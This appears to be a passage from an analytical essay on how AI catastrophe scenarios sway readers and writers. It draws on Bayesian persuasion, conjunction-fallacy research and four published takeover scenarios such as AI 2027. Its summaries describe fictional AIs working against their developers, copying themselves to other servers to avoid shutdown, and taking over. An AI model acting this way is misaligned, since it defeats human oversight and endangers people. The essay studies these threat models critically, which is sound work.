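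The order of priorities can change too. If attackers and defences are independent, a medium attacker against ordinary defences adds 1.2 points and the printed cell adds 0.3. If high attackers meet only strong defences, they add 1.3 and 3.0. Terrorism analysts have argued about this problem for years. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticised the formula in its title, which was the basis of several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that the formula omits correlations between its three terms, and that these correlations can reverse its rankings.

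Attackers also create correlation by choosing where and when to strike. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), by the same two researchers, describes a terrorist with two plans, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. Guarding heavily against plan B seems the obvious choice, and it is the right one if the terrorist simply picks the plan with the better odds.

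But suppose the terrorist can find out beforehand whether plan B will work. If it will, which has a 60% chance, the terrorist uses it. Otherwise the terrorist switches to plan A. Guarding heavily against B then saves an average of 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Guarding lightly against both plans saves an average of (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000 lives, where the second term covers the switch to A. Preparing only for the most likely attack saves fewer lives here because the attacker knows whether B will work. A company that prepares only for the attack in a famous scenario could make the same mistake, particularly if the AI system has read the scenario.

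### What a convincing story is evidence for

The insurer, the journalist and the official all knew the numbers in the table. Most readers don't know them, and may hope to learn from the story whether the risk is high or low. How much they can learn depends on how the writer found the story.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the risk being high and 90% to its being low. A skilled writer sets out to find a convincing story. If the risk is high, the writer has a 95% chance of finding one. If the risk is low, the chance is still 80%, because a clever person with enough time can make most disasters sound workable. After reading the story, the reader should update by Bayes' rule:

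P(high risk given story) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 11.7%

The reader has learned almost nothing from the story, however good it is. They would have learned more from knowing that the writer had searched for one and found nothing. That should lower the 10% to 2.7%, but writers rarely report failed searches.

Figures like 95% and 80% can arise when a writer tries ten plots and keeps one that works. Suppose each plot independently has a 26% chance of holding up if the risk is high and a 15% chance if it is low. A reader who starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high should raise it to about 16% after picking one plot at random and seeing it hold up. If the writer instead chose that plot from ten, the reader should raise it only to about 11.7%. If the writer had tried thirty, the reader's estimate should barely change.

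A writer who prints a single story leaves out how many plots failed, so readers can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. If one of the ten plots held up, the estimate should fall to about 5%, and if four did, it should rise to about 30%.

### The salesman and the prosecutor

The economist Paul Milgrom modeled this kind of selection in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). A salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He may withhold any of them but may not lie, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase, even the bad news.

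The buyer ends up with the opinion that the full data justify. The salesman can always show the full data, so he never chooses a report that would leave the buyer with a lower opinion of the product. A rational buyer who knows the salesman's strategy is also right on average, so with no underestimates to offset them, there can be no overestimates. In practice, the buyer assumes that anything missing is bad, and the salesman discloses to avoid that suspicion.

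If Milgrom's first version applied to risk scenarios, writers would have to publish their failed plots, and readers wouldn't need to worry about selection. It mostly doesn't apply, because readers can't see which plots a writer has discarded. Milgrom's second version is closer. In it, the buyer can take in only a few items of information, and there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. A scenario writer with room for one story is in much the same position as the salesman, except that Milgrom's buyer knows how many items the salesman has. Milgrom suggests treating that number as unknown but doesn't explore the case.

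*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab et al., 2022) studies a sender who chooses one piece of evidence from many. Unlike the salesman, this sender wants both to convey the truth and to push the receiver in some direction, which seems to describe most people who write about AI risk more fairly. When many anecdotes are available, the sender still picks one near an extreme, even though another would very probably reveal the truth almost exactly. The receiver can learn something from the extreme anecdote, but less precisely. In some cases the receiver would do better to listen to a less informed person who shares their preferences than to an expert who doesn't, because the expert has more extreme anecdotes to choose from.

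A scenario writer also differs from Milgrom's salesman in what they have to rank. Milgrom calls one piece of news more favourable than another only if it raises the buyer's opinion more, whatever the buyer believed beforehand. Scenarios can't be ranked this way, because a story about a careless company may impress a reader who has worked at one and annoy a reader who trusts companies. Someone who applies the buyer's suspicion too simply will reason, "If an ordinary AI could do this, they would have shown me that, so it must take a brilliant one." The insurer's 0.3% could come from this inference. The inference isn't justified, because the writer chose the route to catastrophe that was hardest to object to rather than the easiest route.

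The best-known later model gives the persuader more power. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its result truthfully. The judge would convict nobody without an investigation and 30% of defendants with a perfect one.

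Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's best design incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, sees that an incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and convicts all 60. The judge's beliefs are still correct on average, because the judge knows the other 40 are innocent.

The model assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and can't hide a disappointing result, much as medical researchers register a trial before they enrol patients. Most scenario writers have made no such commitment. They can look at several plots, drop the weak ones and stop when they like what they have, so they are more like Milgrom's salesman, who has limited space and an unknown stock. Still, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other way of communicating gains the persuader more than theirs, so their result is an upper limit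 on what a scenario writer can achieve with rational readers.

The writer with the 95% and 80% chances falls well short of that ceiling. Suppose an official will act once they put the chance that the risk is high at 20% or more. The writer's story raises that estimate only to 11.7%, so the official never acts. If the writer instead commits to a stricter test, a story always passes when the risk is high but passes only 44% of the time when it is low. A story that passes then raises the estimate to 20%, so the official acts, and this happens about half the time. The stricter test helps the writer only if they choose it before starting and publish the result whether or not the story passes.

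## What does a detailed story do to the beliefs of readers and writers?

An official who applies Bayes' rule should barely change their estimate of a risk after reading a story that a skilled writer could have produced whether the risk was high or low. People in experiments change their estimates more than that, and they often judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

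The best-known demonstration is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). The two psychologists described Linda, a bright, outspoken 31-year-old woman who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) chose the second answer, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think people answer an easier question, how closely Linda resembles each description, and the mention of feminism improves the resemblance.

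A detail can also make a story seem more probable by supplying a cause. In 1982 the same researchers asked 245 students about a flood and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about other events. Some people in each group estimated the chance of an outcome, and others estimated the chance of that outcome together with a cause.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Cause and outcome |
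|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but the two averages in each row can't both be right. People usually read a published scenario the same way, without the bare outcome to compare it with.

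Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the forecasters who read about Poland first considered how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the Soviets invaded, and that this high figure raised their estimate of the probability that both would happen. That would be a milder form of the journalist's mistake of reporting a 30% conditional probability as the overall risk.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. In another experiment, 171 students read about Mr. P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who is under police investigation, and ranked possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. In the other group, which was told that he might have killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. The researchers found that a motive tends to have this effect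 when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader.

The revisions to the blackout story fit that description closely. In the revised story, the AI system copies itself to other servers because it expects the engineer to switch it off. This detail explains why the blackout continues, sounds natural to a reader who has accepted such a system, and is probably new to someone who said "they would just unplug it". Each extra step the attacker has to get right makes the plot less likely to work but may make it more convincing to readers.

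However, when two details clash, as in "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby", people correctly rate the combination as less probable. A reader who thinks software can't outwit anyone may find the patient saboteur similarly implausible.

### How well the finding has held up

Later experiments mostly find the fallacy, but less often. According to *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), studies that remove possible confusions from the Linda problem get error rates between 10% and 50%. Tversky and Kahneman had already brought the rate down to 56% by asking students which statement they would bet on if they could win $10, and to 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. (One student who had accepted the rule after getting the answer wrong told them, "I thought you only asked for my opinion.")

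The effect also depends on the example. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication in which 1,032 people each estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description. The average was about 10 for bank tellers and 19 for feminist bank tellers, so the effect appeared even with frequency estimates. For James, a dropout from a bohemian family, the average was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republican artists, which is the logical order. *Analyzing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (Veloz and Sobetska, 2024) reviewed experiments from 1983 to 2016 and concluded that most had examined only a narrow part of the possible cases.

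Knowing a subject does little to stop people from judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. When the list contained both an unlikely symptom and the same symptom paired with a typical one, an average of 91% ranked the pair as more likely. Slowing down may help more. In the last of three studies in *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026), adults who thought aloud made fewer of these errors about people's characteristics, but not about draws of poker chips.

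These experiments used scenarios of one or two sentences, while an AI takeover scenario can run to dozens of pages. A long story supplies more causes, but it also gives an expert more chances to find a step they don't believe. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. It seems safe to say that such a story can raise an AI researcher's estimate, but much less safe to assume that it will triple the estimate, as adding the invasion of Poland did for the diplomatic break.

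### Which forecasters were wrong?

The Istanbul result shows only that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent with each other, though it is usually told as a story about people who were taken in by a detail. The forecasters who read about Poland may have guessed too high, or the others may have guessed too low because they couldn't think of a reason for the superpowers to break off relations. If the true chance was 1%, the people with the more detailed question were closer to it. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is little help in deciding whether the chance was 0.14% or 1%.

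Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments shows how a narrower question can help people recall more. Students had one minute to list seven-letter words. Those who looked for words ending in "ing" found 6.4 on average, while those who looked for words with "n" as the sixth letter found only 2.9, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. The students with the broader task missed words they knew.

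Someone who hears the question "Could AI cause a catastrophe?" for the first time may have the same problem, made worse by having no past case to remember. If they answer 0.1% because they can't picture how it would happen, a concrete story supplies what they were missing, and their estimate ought to rise. This is the best argument for writing such stories, and Tversky and Kahneman accept much of it. They say scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on probabilities, but they object to using scenarios as the main way of deciding how probable something is.

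A story can raise a reader's estimate of a risk even if the reader had already thought of everything in it. It may also leave out the possibilities that readers tend to overlook. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge by scenarios favour an outcome that a series of likely steps would produce, such as the success of a plan, over an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A power company's careful safety plan can fail because nobody reads the logs, the one engineer who knows the system is on leave, or a contractor skipped a test, and readers will tend to underestimate the combined probability of these dull failures. A story about a brilliant attacker doesn't correct this, because it describes another plan that succeeds. If the aim is to correct a failure of imagination, several short stories about careless companies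 should do it better than one long story about an exemplary company, even if doubting readers find each of them easier to dismiss.

### Imagining and unpacking

A story may change beliefs even if it gives no reasons. People rate an event as more likely after explaining how it might happen. They might have found new causes for it, or it might simply have become easier to picture. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tried to separate these explanations. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Both outcomes were familiar, so the students had no failure of imagination to correct. The effect could well be larger for an unfamiliar event like an AI takeover,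 but some of the increase might then be justified.

Dividing an outcome into several scenarios, which psychologists call unpacking, also raises estimates of its probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on experts, using scenario exercises of the kind that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. After the experts worked through alternative futures, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas, were more susceptible than "hedgehogs", who fit events into one big theory. Econlib (2006) calls the chapter a fascinating exception to the book's main finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs.

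This result is harder to excuse than the one from Istanbul. When a list of possibilities covers everything that could happen and only one of them can occur, their probabilities must add up to 100%. If the total is higher, at least one of them is too high. Suppose a museum trustee puts the chance of no theft this year at 80%, then reads four vivid stories about thefts involving the fire door, the skylight, a bribed guard and a fake delivery. The trustee gives each a 10% chance but forgets to lower the 80%, so the total is 120%.

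Foxes may be vulnerable to scenarios because they readily change their minds, which usually helps them respond to real events. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by 19%. But a scenario exercise presents events that haven't happened, and a person who treats each one as news will update too much.

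*Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy* found that intelligence analysts are also susceptible to unpacking, and that a standard structured technique did not protect those who used it. Statistically adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then combining the analysts' judgments, worked much better, reducing the average error by 61%.

The simplest such correction is for the trustee to divide every figure by 1.2. The chance of no theft becomes 67%, and the four routes together come to 33%. This removes the contradiction but keeps much of the stories' influence, since 33% is still well above the trustee's original 20%. Whether it is an improvement on 20% depends on whether the trustee had already thought about skylights. The correction also requires having written down a probability of no theft, and people who have just read a single catastrophe story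 seldom write down the probability that nothing happens.

### Do stories raise concern about AI?

The most relevant experiment with AI stories measured how concerned people were before and after reading, rather than their probability estimates. In this study, led by Tabi Ward for an honours thesis, 1,794 people from the US, the UK and Australia read a short story about one of several AI risks, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics.

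All the stories raised concern, and those with an identifiable victim raised it slightly more. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the researchers' summary, reports a difference of 0.06 on their measure of concern, with a standard error of 0.03. Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for nearly all of the extra concern. (One figure's caption reverses the vividness result, apparently by mistake.) The analysis is suggestive, but the researchers did not vary vividness separately from the type of victim, so something else about the stories could be responsible.

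The study didn't measure whether readers came to think the harm was more likely, or whether their beliefs became more accurate. People can become more worried about deepfakes because they now think deepfakes are common, because they now see how much harm deepfakes do, or because someone has just mentioned the subject. Every participant read a story, so there is no control group to show how much concern would have risen from answering the same question twice. The two versions also didn't differ in the strength of the attacker or the competence of the defenders, so the experiment provides little evidence about what skeptical readers gain from a story with an exemplary power company.

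The effect of a single victim may not be dependable either. It comes from research on charity, where people are thought to give more to one named person than to victims described only by statistics. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a record of attempts to repeat one of the classic studies, lists only one replication, from 2024, which found an effect of 0.000. Donating is different from worrying, but given this record, a small effect on worry in one study needs repeating before anyone bases a campaign on it.

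Concern about AI catastrophe may also have less effect than writers hope. Neuroscience News describes three online experiments by political scientists at the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risk, and others read about present harms or benefits. People remained much more worried about present harms than about future catastrophes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that stories about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and don't see how the stories relate to their own lives. Several of them work on campaigns, so this is partly a professional judgement. If they are right, a story can succeed in Ward's sense and still not persuade the trustees to give the curator any money.

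### What happens to the writer

A writer may spend months imagining a catastrophe that a reader imagines for an hour. If repeated imagining keeps adding to the effect that Carroll found, the writer's estimate could change the most. Nobody seems to have tested this on people who write risk scenarios. However, psychologists have spent decades studying the related question of what happens to people's memories after they adjust a message to suit its audience.

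Higgins and Rholes (1978) ran the original experiment. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes it and adds three more. Participants read a short essay about a man's ambiguous behaviour. In one version, which Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) quote, he hardly ever changes his mind, which could make him persistent or stubborn. The experimenter mentioned that the person who would receive their description either liked or disliked him. Participants wrote a kinder description for a reader who liked him, and when they later tried to recall the original essay, they remembered it as kinder too, even two weeks afterwards. The memory effect disappeared when people expected to write a description but never wrote one, so knowing what the audience thought wasn't enough to produce it.

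Echterhoff and colleagues showed that writing for an audience isn't enough to bias the writer's memory. They had 65 students in Cologne read an essay about a man called Michael and then describe him to a reader who either liked or disliked him. Afterwards they told some students that the reader had recognised Michael from the description, and others that the reader had not. Two judges who didn't know the conditions rated how positive each student's memory of the essay was, from −5 to 5. Among students told that the reader had recognised Michael, the average was 0.84 for those who had written to someone who liked him and −0.63 for those who had written to someone who disliked him. Among students told that the reader had not, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00, and the bias had disappeared. In a second experiment, the bias appeared only when students wrote for a member of their own group, largely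 because they trusted an outsider's judgement of people less.

The basic effect has been robust. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025) replicated it in China, both online and face to face.

This suggests that the blackout writer, having conceded that power companies are careful, might come to remember the evidence about them as more reassuring than it was. The writer would then underestimate carelessness, much as the doubting reader does, and might also overestimate how clever an AI system has to be to cause a blackout.

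But the writer thinks the doubting reader is wrong, and people in these experiments don't absorb the views of an audience whose judgement they distrust. The doubter should therefore have little influence on the writer's beliefs. But an outsider with enough authority can still produce the bias. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found this in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, when German students wrote for three Turkish readers who all agreed with one another. A doubter who runs a power grid's security team might have such authority. A scenario also usually has a second audience, the colleagues who read the drafts. Pinelli et al. (2022) studied people who communicated with audiences of opposing views, and found that their memories shifted only towards the audience with whom they felt they shared a view of the matter. So a writer who addresses sceptics may absorb the outlook of the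 colleagues who praise the story. The experiment with Michael suggests that a story affects its writer more when its audience receives it well.

These experiments are limited evidence about AI researchers. They measure how positively people remember a page about a stranger they had no prior opinion of, while an AI researcher has notes to check and years of settled opinions. The effect is more plausible for questions the researcher had never considered before writing, such as how long a company would take to notice an AI system copying itself. The researcher has to choose an answer for the plot, and may later remember it as something they knew.

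People also think differently when they expect to defend their judgements. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). When people know what their audience believes, they tend to move towards that belief, since this is the easiest way to avoid an argument. When they don't know the audience's beliefs, they are more likely to consider several sides and look for flaws in their own reasoning if they learn, before forming an opinion, that a well-informed audience will ask how they reached it. If they learn this only after committing to an opinion, they mostly look for better arguments for it.

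A scenario writer can't simply agree with a doubter, because the story is meant to change the doubter's mind. But the writer can agree about the defenders and disagree about the ending, as in the last draft of the blackout story. Most of the research Lerner and Tetlock cover took place in laboratories, where participants could forget their answers afterward. The writer of a well-known scenario may have to defend its plot in interviews for years, which is close to the situation in which people stop looking for their own mistakes.

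## Do published AI takeover scenarios show the pattern?

The blackout story is invented, so it can't show that real writers strengthen attackers and defenders in this way. Four published texts allow a rough check. Their writers all think AI could take over, but they wrote for different purposes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it automates its own research. AI takes over in one of its two endings, and people stay in control in the other. In February 2025, the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer had published "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years", in which a company called OpenEye loses control of its AI and most of humanity dies. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes a long story, about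 an AI called Sable, that ends in human extinction. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down.

| | *AI 2027* | Clymer's story | The Sable story | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Predict as accurately as possible | Describe a plausible nightmare | Illustrate one way that AI could kill everyone | Recommend a policy |
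| Intended reader | Anyone willing to debate the forecast | General readers online | The public and politicians | US policymakers |
| AI's abilities | Beats the best human coders by March 2027 and all humans at everything by December | Overtakes human experts within about two years | Starts below superintelligence and reaches it late in the story | Matches top human experts in 2035, then stays at that level until 2040 |
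| Defenders' competence | Ordinary security, and good safety researchers whose leaders overrule them in one ending | A company hurrying to stay ahead of rivals | A company with some safeguards, in a world that doesn't know it is under attack | An American government that makes only good choices |
| Probability given | None for the whole story, but 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI | None, but Clymer expects slower and more controllable progress | None for the story, but near certainty of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | 3–15% that the plan happens |

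In the three stories where AI takes over, it becomes extraordinarily capable, as the pattern predicts. But none of these stories has defenders as good as the power company in the last blackout draft. Only *AI 2040* has exemplary defenders, and they mostly succeed. Four famous texts are too few to show what writers usually do, but these four fit at most half of the pattern.

### Ordinary security and good researchers

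*AI 2027* describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that in early 2026 has the security of a typical fast-growing tech company with about 3,000 staff. It can stop low-priority attacks by skilled hackers but is far from able to keep out a foreign state. Chinese spies have been inside the company for years, and in February 2027 China steals its best model. Months later, OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. When US officials finally plan for an AI that turns against its makers, they consider it unlikely.

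OpenBrain's safety researchers do much better. They use many of the tests a skeptical reader might ask about, and by September 2027 they have evidence that the newest model is working against the company. They want to shelve it and bring back the previous one. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so in the takeover ending the company keeps using the new model.

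Readers disagree about how competent the defenders in *AI 2027* are, perhaps because they focus on different groups. The safety team comes across as fairly competent, but the executives and the White House do not.

It also means the story still contains some ordinary remedies, unlike the last blackout draft. OpenBrain could have improved its security a year earlier or listened to its staff. The two endings follow from different responses to the staff's warning.

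### Did the writers expect such a capable AI?

AI 2027 describes a company, OpenBrain, that by September 2027 is running 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. A suspicious reader might conclude that the AI was made this strong so that no objection about the defenders would matter.

Lifland and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, and their own forecasts suggest otherwise. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives their personal estimates of when AI will be able to do all coding and how long superintelligence will take after that. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation (the date by which he thought it was as likely as not to have happened) was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected full coding automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence about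 two years after that. They therefore expected the same kind of attacker as in their story, but later.

The *AI 2027* team also says it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending, unlike the blackout writer, who needed a blackout. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that each step was their best guess at the most likely continuation.

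Choosing the most likely next event at each step guards against working backwards from a disaster, but it doesn't guarantee that the story reaches the most likely ending. Suppose one possible next event has a 40% chance and leads to an AI takeover, while three others have a 20% chance each and leave people in control. A writer who always chooses the most likely event will tell the takeover story, even though people have a 60% chance of staying in control.

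Clymer's story is a clearer case of an attacker that is stronger than its writer expects. Clymer introduces it as a "worst nightmare" rather than a prediction, and doesn't expect AI to progress so quickly or be so hard to control. Clymer's stated reason is that safety researchers, like mechanics making last-minute checks on a spacecraft, have the job of thinking about what could go wrong. That has little to do with readers' doubts. A writer who picks one of the worst plausible futures will usually describe a very capable AI, even if every reader already agrees with them.

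Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the details of the Sable story as a prediction either. They argue that the outcome of building superintelligence is much easier to predict than the path to it, just as an amateur playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. The story therefore serves to argue that at least one such path exists, and support for the near certainty in the book's title has to come from the other chapters. Sable also isn't superintelligent at the start, so readers who doubt that a machine could be can at least follow the first part of the plot.

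### A world that stands still

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in "My response to AI 2027" (July 2025) that *AI 2027* makes defenders too weak, because the leading AI acquires enormous destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He argued that the same technology should also help people filter the air against engineered diseases, repair insecure software, and check whether someone is trying to manipulate them. Buterin still thought that slowing AI down would make the world safer, but he put more weight than the scenario does on strengthening everyone's defences.

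If Buterin is right, *AI 2027* overstates the risk by giving the AI an opponent that fails to adapt, which is the opposite of the blackout story's mistake. A doubting reader would then have good reason to object.

The scenario explains why the rest of the world is behind. OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, tells the public little about them, and shares almost nothing with America's allies until August 2027. This is a reasonable explanation for a few months of secrecy, but it is less convincing for the years after that, when advanced AI is in wide use and people have had time to install better defences. Even then, a stronger economy may not protect defenders who depend on systems from the company that has lost control. Buterin's objection is much stronger if they have capable systems from several independent developers.

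So far the independent developers have stayed closer together than *AI 2027* predicted. Ryuta Hamamoto of the consultancy TIMEWELL notes in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) that the scenario put OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind, whereas its authors' grading found a gap of zero to two months between the leading companies. This supports Buterin's picture of a world with several strong AI systems, though a close rival can also make a company more reluctant to stop and fix a dangerous model.

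### A government that makes only good choices

*AI 2040* has the strongest defenders of the four texts. In 2029, the American president proposes a deal to China, and China accepts. Both countries declare where their AI chips are, let each other's inspectors in, and pause training new models until each can verify what the other is doing. Most of the world joins them. Development resumes in 2030 under four principles: take enough time to be safe, make nearly all AI research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, the countries pause again and spend the next five years working out how to trust it.

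Scott Alexander, who helped write both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, acknowledges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has a reason to. Kokotajlo likewise told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic about the government, which does what the authors recommend.

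*AI 2040* depicts a better government to show what a good policy would achieve, rather than to satisfy a sceptic. That government then limits how capable the attacker can become, so a reader who took the story for a forecast would underestimate the danger. The AI Futures Project warns against that reading, but the scenario does predict what would happen after governments adopted the plan it recommends.

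They also estimated how likely the United States is to follow each of several plans. Hamamoto reproduces these figures from one of the scenario's supplements. The odds in the table show the range of estimates from five of the six authors. The last column shows Lifland's estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover by AI that doesn't share human goals, assuming someone attempts the plan from early 2029.

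| Plan | What happens | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China verify each other's slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and uses its lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | The US regulates its own companies to gain time | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
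| D | Companies race at almost full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

The authors therefore think the plan they recommend is unlikely to happen, and all five consider the race the most likely path. Multiplying the two figures for Plan A gives a 2–11% chance that it both happens and prevents a takeover.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, give the authors' odds as 5–20%, but for "Plan A (or something like it)". That wording covers more futures than Plan A alone, so the range should be higher. Kokotajlo also put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A goes ahead.

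A low chance of adoption isn't a good reason to reject a recommendation. By Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A lowers the chance of a takeover by about half a point. The value of recommending the plan depends on whether campaigning can make its adoption more likely, and whether the 72% is believable. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than plans B to D.

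The blogger Dave Friedman doubts that the plan would get as far as those estimates assume. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he argues that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political change on which the policy depends. He thinks Plan A assumes that America could command its industry the way China does, and that China would be as open to auditors as America is. But American presidents have to deal with Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centres, and the Chinese Communist Party may understand the danger and still refuse to let inspectors near its military research. He also points out that China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make.

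Friedman reports that the project's own analysis found about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. That is a high risk for a plan meant to hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The figure shouldn't be multiplied by Lifland's 72%, because that estimate of how an attempt at Plan A would turn out presumably already allows for the deal breaking down.

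Friedman's objection is strongest against the steps that lead to the deal. Readers who grant the deal can still learn from the scenario whether inspectors would find hidden chips or what people would live on without jobs. The authors have since changed their minds about some of the earlier steps. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he may regret that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would probably come first and make a deal easier.

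TheZvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that few people will study these assumptions. Most will never read the scenario and will reduce it to a few sentences about slowing AI, making a deal with China and monitoring the world's computing power. A summary that short could easily omit the wise president.

### Edits for Washington

Plan A also provides the most direct evidence of audience pressure of any of the four texts. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team moved one section out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too weird. The section covered what superintelligence might do after 2040, including the type of auction that could decide who gets which galaxies. Alexander also mentions a warning against using the term "UBI" (universal basic income) for the payments that replace wages in the story. Team members whom Alexander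 calls more dignified removed the phrase "Golden Path", which an earlier draft used for the approach.

These edits made the document sound more sober to officials, but none of them made an AI more capable or a government more careful. The team adapted its writing to doubting readers by leaving out what sounded strange, although the galaxies still appear in an epilogue and a supplement. This can still mislead, because an official who reads only the main text may agree to the first decade of a plan without realising how far the team expects it to lead.

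### Is *AI 2027* advocacy?

Jason Green-Lowe, who has led the Center for AI Policy, said in a comment that *AI 2027* is really a work of advocacy. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, founded the center, which campaigns for AI safety laws. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. They don't recommend even the happier ending, and they offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

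They did want to influence people, though. They hoped to "spark a broad conversation" about where AI is heading and how to steer it somewhere better, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Rodriguez and Cox report that it reached millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. But a forecaster can want readers to act on a forecast without having changed it for that purpose, as when a doctor predicts a heart attack and tells the patient to stop smoking.

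The date gives the critics a better argument. Hamamoto reports that when the authors finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, while the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. Putting "2027" in the title makes the danger sound more urgent than most of the authors thought it was. In November 2025, seven months after publication, they added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

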